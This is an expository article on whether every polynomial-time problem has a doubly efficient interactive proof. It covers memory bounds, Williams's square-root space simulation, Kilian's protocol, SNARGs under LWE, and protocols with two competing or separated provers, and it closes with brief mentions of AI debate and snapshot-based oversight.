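A negative answer would prove that P ≠ L and P ≠ NC, because the known protocols would give a positive answer if either equality held. If P were equal to L, every problem in P could be solved with memory proportional to log n. The layer-by-layer protocol and the 2016 checkpoint protocol both cover such problems, so all of P would have doubly efficient interactive proofs. If P were equal to NC, every problem in P would have shallow circuits, which the layer-by-layer protocol also covers. These are short derivations from the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues and of Reingold and colleagues.

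For NC, the circuits must be log-space uniform, so a negative answer would leave open the possibility that every problem in P has shallow circuits that no simple algorithm can generate.

The hierarchy theorem also shows that L ≠ PSPACE. Since P lies between the two, it must differ from at least one of them, and most theorists think it differs from both. Either answer to the question about proofs would prove one of these two separations, P ≠ L or P ≠ PSPACE.

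A negative answer would prove much more than P ≠ L, because the protocols cover much more than L. The table shows what would follow in each version.

| Version | If yes, the memory that is enough for every problem in P | If no, what some problem in P doesn't have |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | n times a power of log n | Uniform polynomial-size circuits of depth n, or a polynomial-time algorithm that uses n^0.499 bits |
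| Loose | n^(1+ε), for every ε > 0 | Uniform polynomial-size circuits of depth n, or a polynomial-time algorithm that uses √n bits |
| Fixed power | Slightly more than n^c, for some c | For any given c: uniform polynomial-size circuits of depth just below n^c, or a polynomial-time algorithm that uses just below n^(c/2) bits |

Current techniques for proving that a problem needs a lot of memory fall far short of these bounds. *Unconditional Separation between LL and CLL* (2026) describes Tree Evaluation as the central candidate for a problem in P but not in L. The task is to compute the value at the root of a tree, given values at its leaves and a small function table at every other node. James Cook and Ian Mertz found an algorithm that needs only about log n · log log n bits of memory, barely more than L allows. The obvious method, which evaluates one branch after another, runs in polynomial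 time with about (log n)^2 bits, so the problem already has a doubly efficient proof. Even a proof that Tree Evaluation lies outside L therefore wouldn't help prove a negative answer.

A related result has similar limits. *Lower space bounds for polynomial-time quantum computation* (November 2026) shows that slightly more memory lets a polynomial-time quantum computer solve more problems, but the proof only covers amounts of memory below log n. The paper lists proving anything similar above log n as an open question.

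Goldreich's theorem suggests proving a negative answer by finding a problem in P that needs more than near-linear memory. The natural candidate is H_k, the problem of running an arbitrary program for n^k steps. Here k must be larger than 2, because Ryan Williams showed in 2025 that a computation of T steps needs only about √T bits of memory.

But even if the answer is no, the limit on memory may not be enough to prove it. Perhaps every problem in P is solvable with near-linear memory, and some of them still have no doubly efficient proof.

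### One algorithm or two

A problem can have a fast algorithm and a low-memory algorithm without having one that is both. A possible example is deciding whether there is a route from one vertex to another in a graph with 1,024 vertices and one-way edges, whose table again has 2^20 bits.

The standard method starts at the first vertex and marks every vertex it can reach. It keeps two bits per vertex, one for "reached" and one for "explored", and takes about two million steps, or 0.002 seconds.

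Walter Savitch's 1970 method uses less memory. To find a route of at most 1,024 steps, it tries every vertex as a halfway point and searches for a route of at most 512 steps on either side. It splits those searches in the same way, through ten levels. At each level, the program stores only the current halfway point and which half it is working on. This takes fewer than 150 bits in total, compared with about 2,000 for the standard method. But each level multiplies the work by 2,048, so the program can take 2^110 steps, or about 4 × 10^16 years at a billion steps per second.

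TiSp(T, S) is the class of problems that a single algorithm can solve within T steps and S bits of memory. The 2016 theorem covers TiSp with polynomial time and somewhat less than √n bits. Goldreich points out that it extends to algorithms that toss coins. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a few random bits into many, first reduces the number of coin tosses to about n. The verifier then tosses these coins and sends the results to the prover, who proves what the algorithm outputs when it uses them.

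Every problem with a doubly efficient interactive proof is in BPP and can also be solved in near-linear space, but different algorithms give these two bounds. Simulating the prover and verifier takes polynomial time, but it may not fit in near-linear space because the honest prover can use any polynomial amount of memory. The near-linear space bound comes from exploring every possible conversation between them, which takes exponential time.

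So even if someone extended the 2016 theorem from √n bits to n bits, it wouldn't meet the upper limit. Goldreich's Problem 1.5 is about this gap. It asks for a proof of, or evidence against, at least one of two conjectures:

1. Every problem in P that some algorithm can solve with √n bits of memory, however slowly, has a doubly efficient interactive proof.
2. Every problem with a doubly efficient interactive proof can be solved by a single probabilistic algorithm that runs in polynomial time and uses near-linear memory.

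The checkpoint protocols don't prove conjecture 1, because the honest prover has to run the program whose configurations it sends. If that program is Savitch's, the prover needs at least 2^110 steps. If it is the fast program, the configurations may be too long for the verifier. The layer-by-layer protocol avoids this problem for routes in a graph, because a shallow circuit can combine a table of connections with itself ten times. Other problems in P with a slow, low-memory algorithm may have no such circuit. A proof of conjecture 1 would have to exploit the existence of a low-memory algorithm that the prover has no time to run.

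If conjecture 1 is false, the answer to the main question is no, because the counterexample would be a problem in P.

Conjecture 2 is true for any problem whose honest prover needs only near-linear memory, since a single machine can then simulate both parties. It is far from obvious in general, as the following example shows. Suppose three pointers sit on bits of the photograph. At each step, a fixed rule allows two moves, depending on the three bits, and each move shifts one pointer to a neighbouring bit. The problem is to decide whether the pointers can get from the first bit to the last. There are 2^60 ways to place three pointers, so this is again a route problem, on a graph with 2^60 vertices.

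| Method | Memory | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mark every arrangement reached | At least 2^60 bits (144 petabytes) | About 2^60, or a small multiple |
| Savitch's halfway points | About 4,000 bits | Up to 2^3660 |

This problem has a doubly efficient proof. Combining the table of connections with itself 60 times takes a circuit with about n^9 gates, which is polynomial, and a depth of less than 4,000. The layer-by-layer verifier needs at most a few million steps, not much more than it takes to read the photograph. Conjecture 2 therefore implies that, for any fixed number of pointers, some polynomial-time algorithm solves the pointer problem with near-linear memory. Neither method in the table does this. A compromise that Greg Barnes, Jonathan Buss, Walter Ruzzo and Baruch Schieber published in the 1990s runs in polynomial time, but it reduces the memory by a factor smaller than any fixed power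 of the number of vertices, so it still needs close to n^3 bits. A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem with near-linear memory would disprove conjecture 2.

If both conjectures were true, any problem in P with a slow algorithm that uses √n bits would also have a probabilistic algorithm that runs in polynomial time with near-linear memory. If conjecture 2 were true and the answer to the main question were yes, every polynomial-time program could be replaced by one that uses near-linear memory and still runs in polynomial time.

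### The state of the question in December 2026

The question still appears to be open. The newest general protocol, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, doesn't cover all of P.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Fortnow on Computational Complexity. None of the theoretical computer science headings in the *OpenAI Math Collection* mentions doubly efficient proofs. The nearest entries are a proof that coin tosses don't let logarithmic-space machines solve more problems and a simulation of T steps of a single-tape machine in about T^(2/5) bits of memory. Neither provides a doubly efficient protocol for all of P or a problem in P that needs more than near-linear memory. Fortnow adds that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so the absence of a result is little evidence of how hard this one is.

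The closest result on interactive proofs from the following weeks is Yupan Liu's theorem that QIP(2) = PSPACE, which Aaronson mentions in a post of 25 November. It shows that two-message quantum interactive proofs are as powerful as those with any polynomial number of messages. The verifier may take any polynomial amount of time and the honest prover may be arbitrarily slow, so the theorem doesn't address either party's efficiency.

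Experts disagree about how soon anyone might prove the separations that an answer would imply. Fortnow compares using language models on P versus NP to having many cavemen work together to get to the moon. A reader replied that people could once have said the same about Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, whose proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. Aaronson had lowered his probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. A day later, matrix multiplication was proved to need at least about n^(9/4) steps, a result he had expected to be almost as hard as P ≠ NP. He now feels that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

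Such a proof would also establish P ≠ PSPACE, but it wouldn't answer the question about doubly efficient proofs. A positive answer implies P ≠ PSPACE, but P ≠ PSPACE doesn't imply a positive answer. A proof of P ≠ L would also leave both answers possible, because the problems in P that need more memory than L allows might still need little enough for the known protocols.

The problem's status could also change without much notice. Aaronson describes OpenAI and Anthropic uploading new proofs to their public repositories without a press release.

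## How little memory a long computation needs

Goldreich's limit on memory rules out a doubly efficient proof only for problems that need more than near-linear memory, so what it excludes depends on how much memory long computations need. Until 2025, the best general simulation of a T-step computation reduced the memory by only a logarithmic factor. Then Ryan Williams showed that about √T bits are enough on a standard kind of machine. On that machine, the limit no longer excludes any computation of up to about n^2 steps. But nobody has turned the theorem into doubly efficient proofs for such computations, because the simulation takes exponential time.

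### The 1977 bound

The model here is the multitape Turing machine, which has a fixed number of tapes divided into cells and one head on each tape. In each step, each head reads and writes one cell and then moves at most one cell left or right. A machine that runs for T steps can visit at most about T cells, so a constant times T bits of memory is always enough.

In 1977 John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant reduced this to T/log T, which is 2.4 petabytes instead of 144 in the running example. Their method divides the run into blocks, stores the results of some blocks and recomputes the others when it needs them. Theorists describe this as a game with pebbles, where a pebble on a block means its result is in memory. The player may put a pebble on a block only if all the blocks it depends on have pebbles, and tries to reach the last block with as few pebbles as possible. Williams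 (2025) notes in lecture slides that this approach can't do better than T/log T, because some patterns of dependence need that many pebbles.

For decades, theorists seem to have commonly believed that no method could simulate T steps with T^(1−ε) bits, for any constant ε > 0, according to *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025). Some built on this belief. In 1986 Michael Sipser showed that a large class of randomized algorithms can work without randomness, provided that some problems take 2^m steps on inputs of length m and can't be solved with 2^(0.99m) bits. Computational Complexity's *You Need Much Less Memory than Time* (2025) describes Sipser's result as the first of its kind.

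If Sipser's assumption had been true, some problem in P would have had no doubly efficient interactive proof. Take a problem of the kind he assumed to exist, and pad its inputs with filler from length m to length n = 2^(m/2). The 2^m steps are then n^2 steps, so the padded problem is in P. If it had a doubly efficient proof, some algorithm would solve it with n^1.1 = 2^(0.55m) bits of memory. The same algorithm would solve the original problem, using less memory than the assumption allows. Williams's theorem refutes the assumption, so this argument can't show that the answer is no.

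### Dividing the run into a tree

Williams also starts by cutting the run into blocks of b steps and the tapes into segments of b cells. A lemma from the 1977 paper shows that any machine can be rebuilt, with one extra tape and a constant-factor increase in running time, so that its heads cross from one segment to another only at the end of a block.

To simulate one block, we need the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the contents of the segment under each head. Those contents come from the most recent earlier block in which the head visited that segment. Each block therefore depends on the previous block and at most one other block for each tape.

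We can draw these dependences as a tree. The last block is the root, the blocks it depends on are its children, and so on down to the leaves, which are segments that hold part of the input or are still blank. A block that several others depend on appears in several places. The tree is far too large to write down, but the simulation can compute any part of it on demand. Finding the value at the root is a case of Tree Evaluation, the problem that theorists once hoped would separate L from P. Each value has about b bits, and the tree is about T/b levels high.

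The tree's shape depends on where the heads go, which we don't know in advance, so the simulation tries every possible route. At the end of a block, each head stays in its segment or moves to one of the two neighbouring segments, so two bits per tape for each block are enough to describe the whole route. If a guessed route is wrong, the simulation of some block won't match it, and that block's value becomes a failure message that passes up to the root. The simulation then tries the next route.

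Evaluating the tree one branch at a time saves no memory, because it takes about b bits at each of T/b levels, or about T bits in total. James Cook and Ian Mertz had already found a better algorithm for Tree Evaluation, which Williams considers fortunate. If the reduction had come first, theorists, including Williams, would probably have seen it as a sign that no better algorithm existed.

### Computing in memory that is already full

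Cook and Mertz's algorithm uses the same memory at every level of the tree, even while that memory holds other data. For example, suppose a node has to multiply the values of its two children, 3 and 4, with all arithmetic modulo 13. The only two registers available hold 5 and 2 from another part of the calculation, and they must hold 5 and 2 again at the end.

For w = 1, 3 and 9, the algorithm multiplies both registers by w, adds the children's values to them, and multiplies the results together.

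| w | First register, 5w + 3 | Second register, 2w + 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 11 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The products add up to 23, which is 10 modulo 13. Dividing by 3 gives the correct answer, 3 · 4 = 12, because 3 · 12 = 36 is also 10 modulo 13.

The leftover values cancel out. Each product is (5w + 3)(2w + 4) = 10w^2 + 26w + 12. The three values of w sum to 13 and their squares sum to 91. Both sums are multiples of 13, so only the three 12s remain. After each round, the algorithm subtracts the children's values and undoes the multiplication, which restores the registers.

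This works whatever the registers contain, so the algorithm can compute a child's value in the same registers that hold its parent's data. For each level of the tree, it only needs to record the current w and which child it is working on.

The functions in Williams's tree are more complicated than a product, since each one simulates b steps of a machine. The algorithm replaces them with low-degree extensions, the polynomials that also appear in sum-check. Their degree is at most proportional to b, and w must take slightly more values than the degree, so the note at each level takes about log b bits. In total, the registers take about b bits and the notes take about (T/b) · log b bits.

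### Choosing the block length

Longer blocks need larger registers but create fewer levels. The next table shows the trade-off for T = 2^60, ignoring constant factors such as the number of tapes.

| Block length b | Number of blocks | Registers, in bits | Notes, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 2.2 × 10^13 | 2.7 terabytes |
| 2^30 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 3.2 × 10^10 | 4.2 gigabytes |
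| √(T log T), about 2^33 | 1.4 × 10^8 | 8.3 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 | 1.6 gigabytes |
| 2^40 | 1.0 × 10^6 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 4.2 × 10^7 | 137 gigabytes |

The best block length is close to √(T log T), and the total memory is then also about √(T log T). In the running example, the 36.5-year computation is divided into 139 million blocks that each take about eight seconds.

If the notes took a constant number of bits per level instead of log b, the bound would fall to √T. A slightly better algorithm for Tree Evaluation treats several levels as one, but Oded Goldreich points out in comments on *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space* that it doesn't help here, where the values are much longer than the tree is high. Merging g levels divides the notes by g but multiplies the registers by about 2^g. As of November 2026, *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log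 t)* still gives √(T log T) as the bound for ordinary multitape machines.

### Why quadratic time is special

For T = n^2, Williams's bound is n · √(2 log n), which is near-linear even in the strict reading, but for larger powers of n the bound is not near-linear. The table shows the bounds for the photograph, again without constant factors. For comparison, n · log n is about 2.1 × 10^7 bits, or 2.6 megabytes.

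| Steps T | 1977 bound, T/log T | Williams's bound, √(T log T) |
|---|---|---|
| n^2 = 2^40 | 2.7 × 10^10 bits (3.4 gigabytes) | 6.6 × 10^6 bits (0.8 megabytes) |
| n^3 = 2^60 | 1.9 × 10^16 bits (2.4 petabytes) | 8.3 × 10^9 bits (1 gigabyte) |
| n^4 = 2^80 | 1.5 × 10^22 bits (1.9 zettabytes) | 9.8 × 10^12 bits (1.2 terabytes) |

A problem solvable in n^3 steps might therefore need far more than near-linear memory. These are only upper bounds, though, and nobody has proved that any such problem exists.

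Quadratic time is also long enough for a prover to be useful. Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N^2 Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, gives a lower bound for a standard problem in program analysis. The input describes a machine with finitely many states and a stack, like the call stack of a recursive program, and the problem is whether the machine can get from one given state to another, starting and ending with an empty stack. No multitape machine can solve this in N^(2−ε) steps on inputs of size N, for any ε > 0, so a near-linear verifier on such a machine could not solve it alone. The result doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis, unlike earlier lower bounds for the problem, some of which relied on hypotheses refuted in autumn 2026. The best known algorithms take about N^3 steps. If there were an algorithm that took about N^2 steps on a multitape machine, Goldreich's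 limit could not rule out a doubly efficient proof for this problem.

Williams's theorem also implies a weak form of P ≠ PSPACE. Suppose n^1.9 steps were enough for every problem that can be solved with n bits of memory. The simulation would then solve them all with slightly more than n^0.95 bits, which contradicts the space hierarchy theorem. So some problems solvable with n bits of memory take almost n^2 steps. To prove P ≠ PSPACE, theorists would have to show that for every power of n, some of these problems take more steps than that.

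### Other kinds of machine

The proof relies on the heads moving slowly. In b steps, a head can reach only neighbouring segments, so each block depends on few others. An ordinary computer can jump to any address at every step, so one block could depend on b different earlier blocks. Just recording these dependencies could take nearly T bits. Williams's theorem covers random-access programs whose sequence of addresses is easy to compute in advance, but not random-access programs in general.

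The first substantial saving for random-access machines came from OpenAI in September 2026. It followed from OpenAI's simulation of T steps of a single-tape machine in about T^(2/5) bits. A single-tape machine can imitate T steps of a random-access machine in about T^2 steps, so simulating the random-access machine takes about (T^2)^(2/5) = T^(4/5) bits (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, *Catalytic Tree Evaluation from Matching Vectors*, 2026). The table leaves out logarithmic factors except where they are the whole saving.

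| Machine | Memory for T steps | Longest running time that fits in near-linear memory |
|---|---|---|
| One tape | T^(2/5) | n^2.5 |
| Several tapes | √T | n^2 |
| Several two-dimensional tapes | T^(2/3) | n^1.5 |
| Random access | T^(4/5) | n^1.25 |
| Several tapes and coin tosses | T/√(log T) | n |

Coin tosses cause trouble because the simulation computes the same block many times, and the coins would have to land the same way each time.

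Many familiar algorithms run almost as fast on several tapes as on an ordinary computer. Williams's slides list sorting, the fast Fourier transform and circuit evaluation, and pose the open problem of finding one that takes linear time with random access but more than near-linear time on tapes. There is evidence that such problems exist. In *Separating RAM and Multitape Turing Machines with Short Random Oracles*, Chen and Wang (2026) let both machines query a random function and construct a task that takes n steps with random access but nearly n^2 on tapes. They argue that a practical hash function such as SHA-256 could replace the random function. So a computation that takes n^2 steps on an ordinary computer may take far more on tapes, and these methods may not fit it in near-linear memory.

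Williams shows that a version of the simulation still works for programs that query an oracle, as long as no query is longer than about one block. It works because Cook and Mertz's algorithm treats the function at each node as a black box, whereas the layer-by-layer protocol needs a formula for every gate.

### Why this gives no doubly efficient proof

The simulation saves memory by repeatedly recomputing the same things. It tries every route for the heads, visits a tree of exponential size for each one, and takes about 2^b steps to evaluate a single low-degree extension. Henzinger and colleagues give its total time as 2^(O(√(T log T))).

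A program that runs on the photograph for n^2 steps takes 18 minutes. With the hidden constant set to 1, its low-memory version takes 2^(6.6 million) steps, a number with about two million digits. The checkpoint protocols therefore have the same problem as with Savitch's method. A prover that runs the low-memory version is far from efficient, and one that runs the original may have to send configurations of up to about n^2 bits, which take as long to read as the program takes to run.

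The verifier would be too slow even if the prover could take exponential time. In the best protocol, by Joshua Cook (not the Cook of Cook and Mertz), the verifier takes about S times the logarithm of the computation's running time. The low-memory version has S = √(T log T), and the logarithm of its running time is also about √(T log T), so the verifier would take about T log T steps, more than the T steps of the original program. It would need 12 hours to check the 18-minute computation.

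A faster simulation wouldn't be enough by itself either. Even if one ran in polynomial time with S = √(T log T) bits of memory, the verifier in the checkpoint protocols would still take at least about S^2 steps, which is again T log T. If someone also reduced that S^2 to S, as Goldreich hopes, every quadratic-time computation on a multitape machine would have a doubly efficient proof.

Recent progress on Tree Evaluation might seem to supply the faster simulation. Cook and Mertz's algorithm takes about n^(log log n) steps on an input of length n, because each level repeats the work of the level below it many times. In April 2026, Asadi and Cleve reduced this to polynomial time in *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling*. Their algorithm handles several levels at once, adding the values at the bottom of these levels to registers that already hold other data and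 keeping them there until it has finished with all the levels above. For any ε > 0, it takes n^(1/ε + O(1)) steps and uses about (log n)^(1+ε) bits, compared with (log n)^2 for the obvious method.

Here, however, n is the length of a tree written out in full, including a table for the function at every node. A node that combines two b-bit values has a table with 2^(2b) rows. In the simulation of the 18-minute program, b is about 6.6 million, so an algorithm that takes time polynomial in the size of the tree still takes time exponential in √T. Henzinger and colleagues reduce Williams's simulation to 2^(O(√T)) steps and √T bits of free memory. For the 18-minute program, this lowers the exponent from 6.6 million to about one million. Their algorithm also needs an enormous second memory full of other data, which it may change but must restore by the end.

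### Below the square root

If every polynomial-time computation had a doubly efficient interactive proof, n^1.1 bits of memory would be enough to simulate any computation of n^k steps. Writing T for n^k, this is T^(1.1/k) bits, and the exponent approaches zero as k grows. Williams's theorem gives an exponent of about 1/2 for every k, so a positive answer would require simulations that use much less memory when k is large.

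With the known method of evaluating blocks, applying the theorem again to each block doesn't save more memory. Running a block on ordinary bits takes b steps, so the theorem could perhaps reduce its memory to about √b bits, and repeating this could bring the total down to T^ε bits. But Cook and Mertz's algorithm also evaluates the block's low-degree extension at other points of a field. The known method for this takes about 2^b steps and b bits of memory, which is too many steps for the theorem to reduce the memory.

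Williams gave a reason to think this obstacle would be hard to remove. A sufficiently fast way to evaluate one natural type of extension, the multilinear one, would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which roughly says that satisfiability problems can't be solved much faster than by trying every assignment. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis announced in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* also refutes the strong version, so that reason no longer holds. This removes an argument against recursion, but it doesn't provide a way to evaluate the extension of a long computation in little memory.

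Williams has since announced that he and Danil Sibgatullin have extended low-memory simulation beyond multitape machines. The announcement, in the abstract of the talk *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (Williams, 2026), gives no bounds.

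## Weaker guarantees that reach every polynomial-time computation

No known doubly efficient proof covers the program that keeps a table of 2^30 bits and uses each value it reads to decide which entry to read next. But a verifier can check that program, and every other polynomial-time program, in near-linear time if we assume that the prover can't solve certain hard problems, that one of two competing provers is honest, or that two provers can't communicate.

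### Kilian's protocol

Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol starts from a probabilistically checkable proof, a text that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen bits. For a computation of T steps, such a text has about T bits times a power of log T. In the running example it might have 2^72 bits, or 590 exabytes, so the prover can't send it. The verifier can't just ask for the bits it wants either, because the test only works if the text is fixed before the prover learns which bits the verifier will read. Otherwise, a cheating prover could make up bits that fit the questions.

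Kilian fixes the text with a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short fingerprint of, say, 256 bits. The function must be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint in a feasible amount of time. The protocol has four messages:

1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends its description.
2. The prover runs the program, writes the text and cuts it into pieces. It hashes each piece, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint is left. It sends this last one, the root.
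3. The verifier sends the positions it wants to read.
4. The prover opens these positions. For each one, it sends the piece of text and the fingerprints that the verifier needs to recompute the root.

With eight pieces, for example, the prover opens piece 3 by sending it with the fingerprints of piece 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The verifier hashes piece 3, combines the result with the other fingerprints in that order, and checks that the final value equals the root.

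In the running example, each opening contains up to 72 fingerprints, or 2.3 kilobytes. Suppose each test reads ten bits and misses a false claim with probability 1/2. Forty tests then need 400 openings, totaling less than a megabyte. The verifier computes about 29,000 hashes and makes a few passes through the photograph. The program's memory doesn't matter, because the verifier never sees a configuration.

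To see why a prover with limited computing power can't cheat, suppose we save its state just after it sends the root, ask for some positions, restore the state, ask for others, and repeat this many times. If the prover always gives the same answer for the same position, its answers form a single text, and no text for a false claim passes the test often. If it gives two different answers for one position, both lead to the same root, so two different inputs somewhere on the way must have the same fingerprint, and we have found a collision.

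A prover with unlimited computing power can wait for the verifier's questions and then search for pieces that pass the test and still hash to the same root. For a good 256-bit hash function, finding even one collision takes about 2^128 evaluations, or 10^22 years at a billion per second.

### Fewer messages

If the verifier could hide which positions it wants, it could ask for them at the start, and the prover would not need to send a root. Private information retrieval makes this possible. A client encrypts the position of a database entry, and the server computes an encrypted answer from the whole database without learning which entry it was. Here the database is the prover's text.

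Even when the positions are hidden, a prover may still be able to cheat, because it doesn't have to answer from a fixed text. It can compute all its answers together from all the encrypted questions, so the answers may be correlated in ways that no fixed text allows. Yael Kalai, Ran Raz and Ron Rothblum designed a text for computations in P that is secure against such provers. Goldreich notes that their version needed retrieval schemes secure against somewhat more than polynomial time, and that later work reduced this to ordinary polynomial security. Therefore, if retrieval schemes with polynomial security exist, every problem in P has a doubly efficient argument with two messages.

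In a succinct non-interactive argument, or SNARG, the prover sends one short message and the verifier sends none, though someone has to generate public parameters beforehand. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, credit Choudhuri, Jain and Jin with SNARGs for all deterministic polynomial-time computations, under the assumption that the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard.

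LWE is the problem of finding secret numbers that satisfy a list of equations only approximately. For example, suppose that, modulo 13, 3a + 5b is within 1 of 6 and 7a + 2b is within 1 of 10. One solution is a = 2 and b = 5, which gives 5 and 11. If the equations were exact, Gaussian elimination would find the solution quickly. But with hundreds of unknowns, the errors grow each time elimination combines two equations, until they hide the solution. The assumption that LWE is hard implies that collision-resistant hash functions and private information retrieval exist, so it is enough for all the arguments described here.

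In these SNARGs, the prover computes a fingerprint of the memory after every step. Each step then becomes a small claim that the step turns a memory with one fingerprint into a memory with the next. The certificate for this claim is the few memory cells that the step reads or changes, with their openings. The prover then uses a batch argument to prove all T claims, with a proof hardly longer than a proof of one.

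Statistically sound batching runs into the "rate-1" obstacle, but rate-1 batch arguments exist under LWE. Goldwasser and Kalai report that two groups used them to build arguments that the prover can update after every step without keeping a record of earlier steps. The prover therefore no longer has to store anything like 590 exabytes.

In Goldwasser and Kalai's own version, verification takes n steps times a polynomial in log T and the security parameter λ. A larger λ means larger keys and a harder problem for an attacker. If T is polynomial in λ, security requires only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves LWE. For longer computations, LWE must be hard even for attackers that run in time polynomial in T.

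### What it takes for an argument not to be a proof

All of these arguments depend on unproved assumptions, and Goldreich shows why. If a problem has an argument that is not also a proof, then some problem in PSPACE has no polynomial-size circuits, which theorists believe but have not been able to prove.

Goldreich's proof considers the best cheating strategy. We can assume the prover sends one bit at a time. Let f be the function that maps the input and the conversation so far to the bit that maximises the prover's chance of success.

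A machine with polynomial memory can compute f, an optimal strategy for a cheating prover, as in the proof that IP lies in PSPACE. If every problem in PSPACE had polynomial-size circuits, possibly a different circuit for each input length, then a circuit for f would be a polynomial-size cheating prover that does as well as an unlimited one. Computational soundness limits the success of every polynomial-size prover, so it would also limit the success of an unlimited prover, and the argument would be a proof.

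Goldreich defines computational soundness against circuits instead of ordinary algorithms. This covers cheating provers that have gathered useful information in advance.

Every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits, so by Goldreich's theorem, an argument that is not a proof also implies P ≠ PSPACE. Suppose someone showed, without any assumptions, that every problem in P has a doubly efficient argument. If all these arguments were also proofs, the main question would have a positive answer, which implies P ≠ PSPACE. If even one were not a proof, P ≠ PSPACE would follow from Goldreich's theorem. So removing the cryptographic assumptions is at least as hard as separating P from PSPACE, even if only computational soundness is required.

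The limit on memory shows that some doubly efficient arguments may be impossible to make statistically sound. Suppose that a problem in P needs n^2 bits of memory. Under LWE, it has a doubly efficient argument, but no such argument can be statistically sound, because the problem would then have an algorithm that uses near-linear memory. An unlimited prover can therefore break every such argument for this problem.

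There must be false claims, on arbitrarily long inputs, that the unlimited prover can get accepted with probability above 1 − 1/n, far more than the allowed error of 1/2. If it failed with probability at least 1/n on every false claim, the low-memory machine that computes the value of the game could still tell true claims from false ones by keeping about log n more digits. Repeating the protocol doesn't help, since the repeated protocol is another doubly efficient argument for the same problem.

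None of this makes the arguments unsafe against realistic provers. The attack exists, but it may take exponential time.

### Two provers, one of them honest

If two provers run the same deterministic program on the same input and report different results, at least one of them is wrong. The verifier can find out which by bisecting the list of configurations.

For example, suppose a program starts with 3 and doubles it eight times modulo 13, giving the values 3, 6, 12, 11, 9, 5, 10, 7 and 1. The honest prover reports 1, and a cheating prover reports 5. The verifier asks both for the value after four steps, and both answer 9. It then asks for the value after six steps, and the honest prover answers 10 while the cheating prover answers 11. When it asks for the value after five steps, both answer 5. The provers therefore disagree about the sixth step, so the verifier doubles 5, gets 10, and rejects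 the cheating prover's claim.

The general procedure keeps track of a step at which the provers agree and a later one at which they disagree. These are initially the start of the computation, where both have the same input, and the end. In each round, the verifier asks both provers for the configuration halfway between the two steps. If the answers agree, the halfway point replaces the earlier step, and if they differ, it replaces the later one. After log T rounds, or 60 in the running example, the two steps are next to each other, and the verifier carries out the disputed step itself. Even if the cheating prover changes its answers between rounds, the search still ends at a disputed step.

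The honest prover can rerun the program from the last point of agreement whenever it needs a configuration. This takes T/2 steps for the first round, T/4 for the second and so on, so the whole dispute takes less computation than one additional run.

If the provers send complete configurations, the verifier reads about 2 · S · log T bits. For the program with a table of 2^30 bits, reading them takes about two minutes, compared with 36.5 years for the checkpoint protocols. But if the program uses 2^60 bits, reading them takes 4,400 years.

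With a hash function, the provers can send the root of each configuration's hash tree instead. Sixty rounds then take less than four kilobytes. To settle the disputed step, the provers open the few memory cells it uses, and the verifier computes the next root. This works for all of P, but the verifier must now assume that one prover is honest and that the other can't find collisions, which could let it open a memory cell with the wrong contents.

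In 2013 Gillat Kol and Ran Raz removed the need for the hash function by combining Goldwasser and colleagues' layer-by-layer protocol with earlier protocols for competing provers. For log-space uniform circuits, the provers and the verifier exchange only polylogarithmically many bits, even if the circuit's depth equals the computation's running time. The verifier also makes one pass through the input. It can therefore check any problem in P in near-linear time if one of the two provers is honest, even if the other has unlimited computing power.

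Assuming that one prover is honest is weaker than BOINC's assumption that most volunteers given the same task are right. With bisection, a single honest volunteer can win against any number of others, one dispute at a time. But if both provers report the same wrong result, there is no dispute, and the verifier accepts it. If they report different wrong results, bisection exposes one of them but doesn't show that the other is right.

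*How to Avoid Debate* lists further conditions for AI systems that debate each other, where the computation may consult human judgement as an oracle. The two systems must have equal abilities and the right incentives to argue. For an ordinary deterministic program, the honest prover only needs to be able to run the program, however capable its opponent is.

### Provers who cannot communicate

A verifier can also use two provers without assuming that either is honest, as long as they can't communicate during the questioning. Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced this model in 1988. It resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms.

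The provers, A and B, first agree on a text like the one in Kilian's protocol. The verifier then asks A for the ten bits of one test and asks B for one of those ten, which it picks at random. It accepts if A's bits pass the test and B's bit matches A's value for it.

B sees only one position at a time, so its possible answers form a fixed text. If the claim is false, this text fails the test with probability at least 1/2. When the text fails, A can pass only by changing at least one of the ten bits, and B's bit exposes the change with probability at least 1/10. The verifier therefore catches the provers in each round with probability at least 1/20, and about 540 rounds reduce the error below one in a trillion.

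This protocol covers all of P with a verifier that runs in near-linear time, needs no cryptography, and works against provers with unlimited computing power. However, it is hard to ensure that the provers can't communicate, since two computers on the internet can easily do so.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get a similar effect with a single AI model. The verifier saves a snapshot of the model, asks a question, restores the snapshot and asks the next one. The model has no memory of the other questions, so its answer to each one can't depend on them. The analysis of Kilian's protocol rewinds the prover in the same way, but only as a thought experiment.

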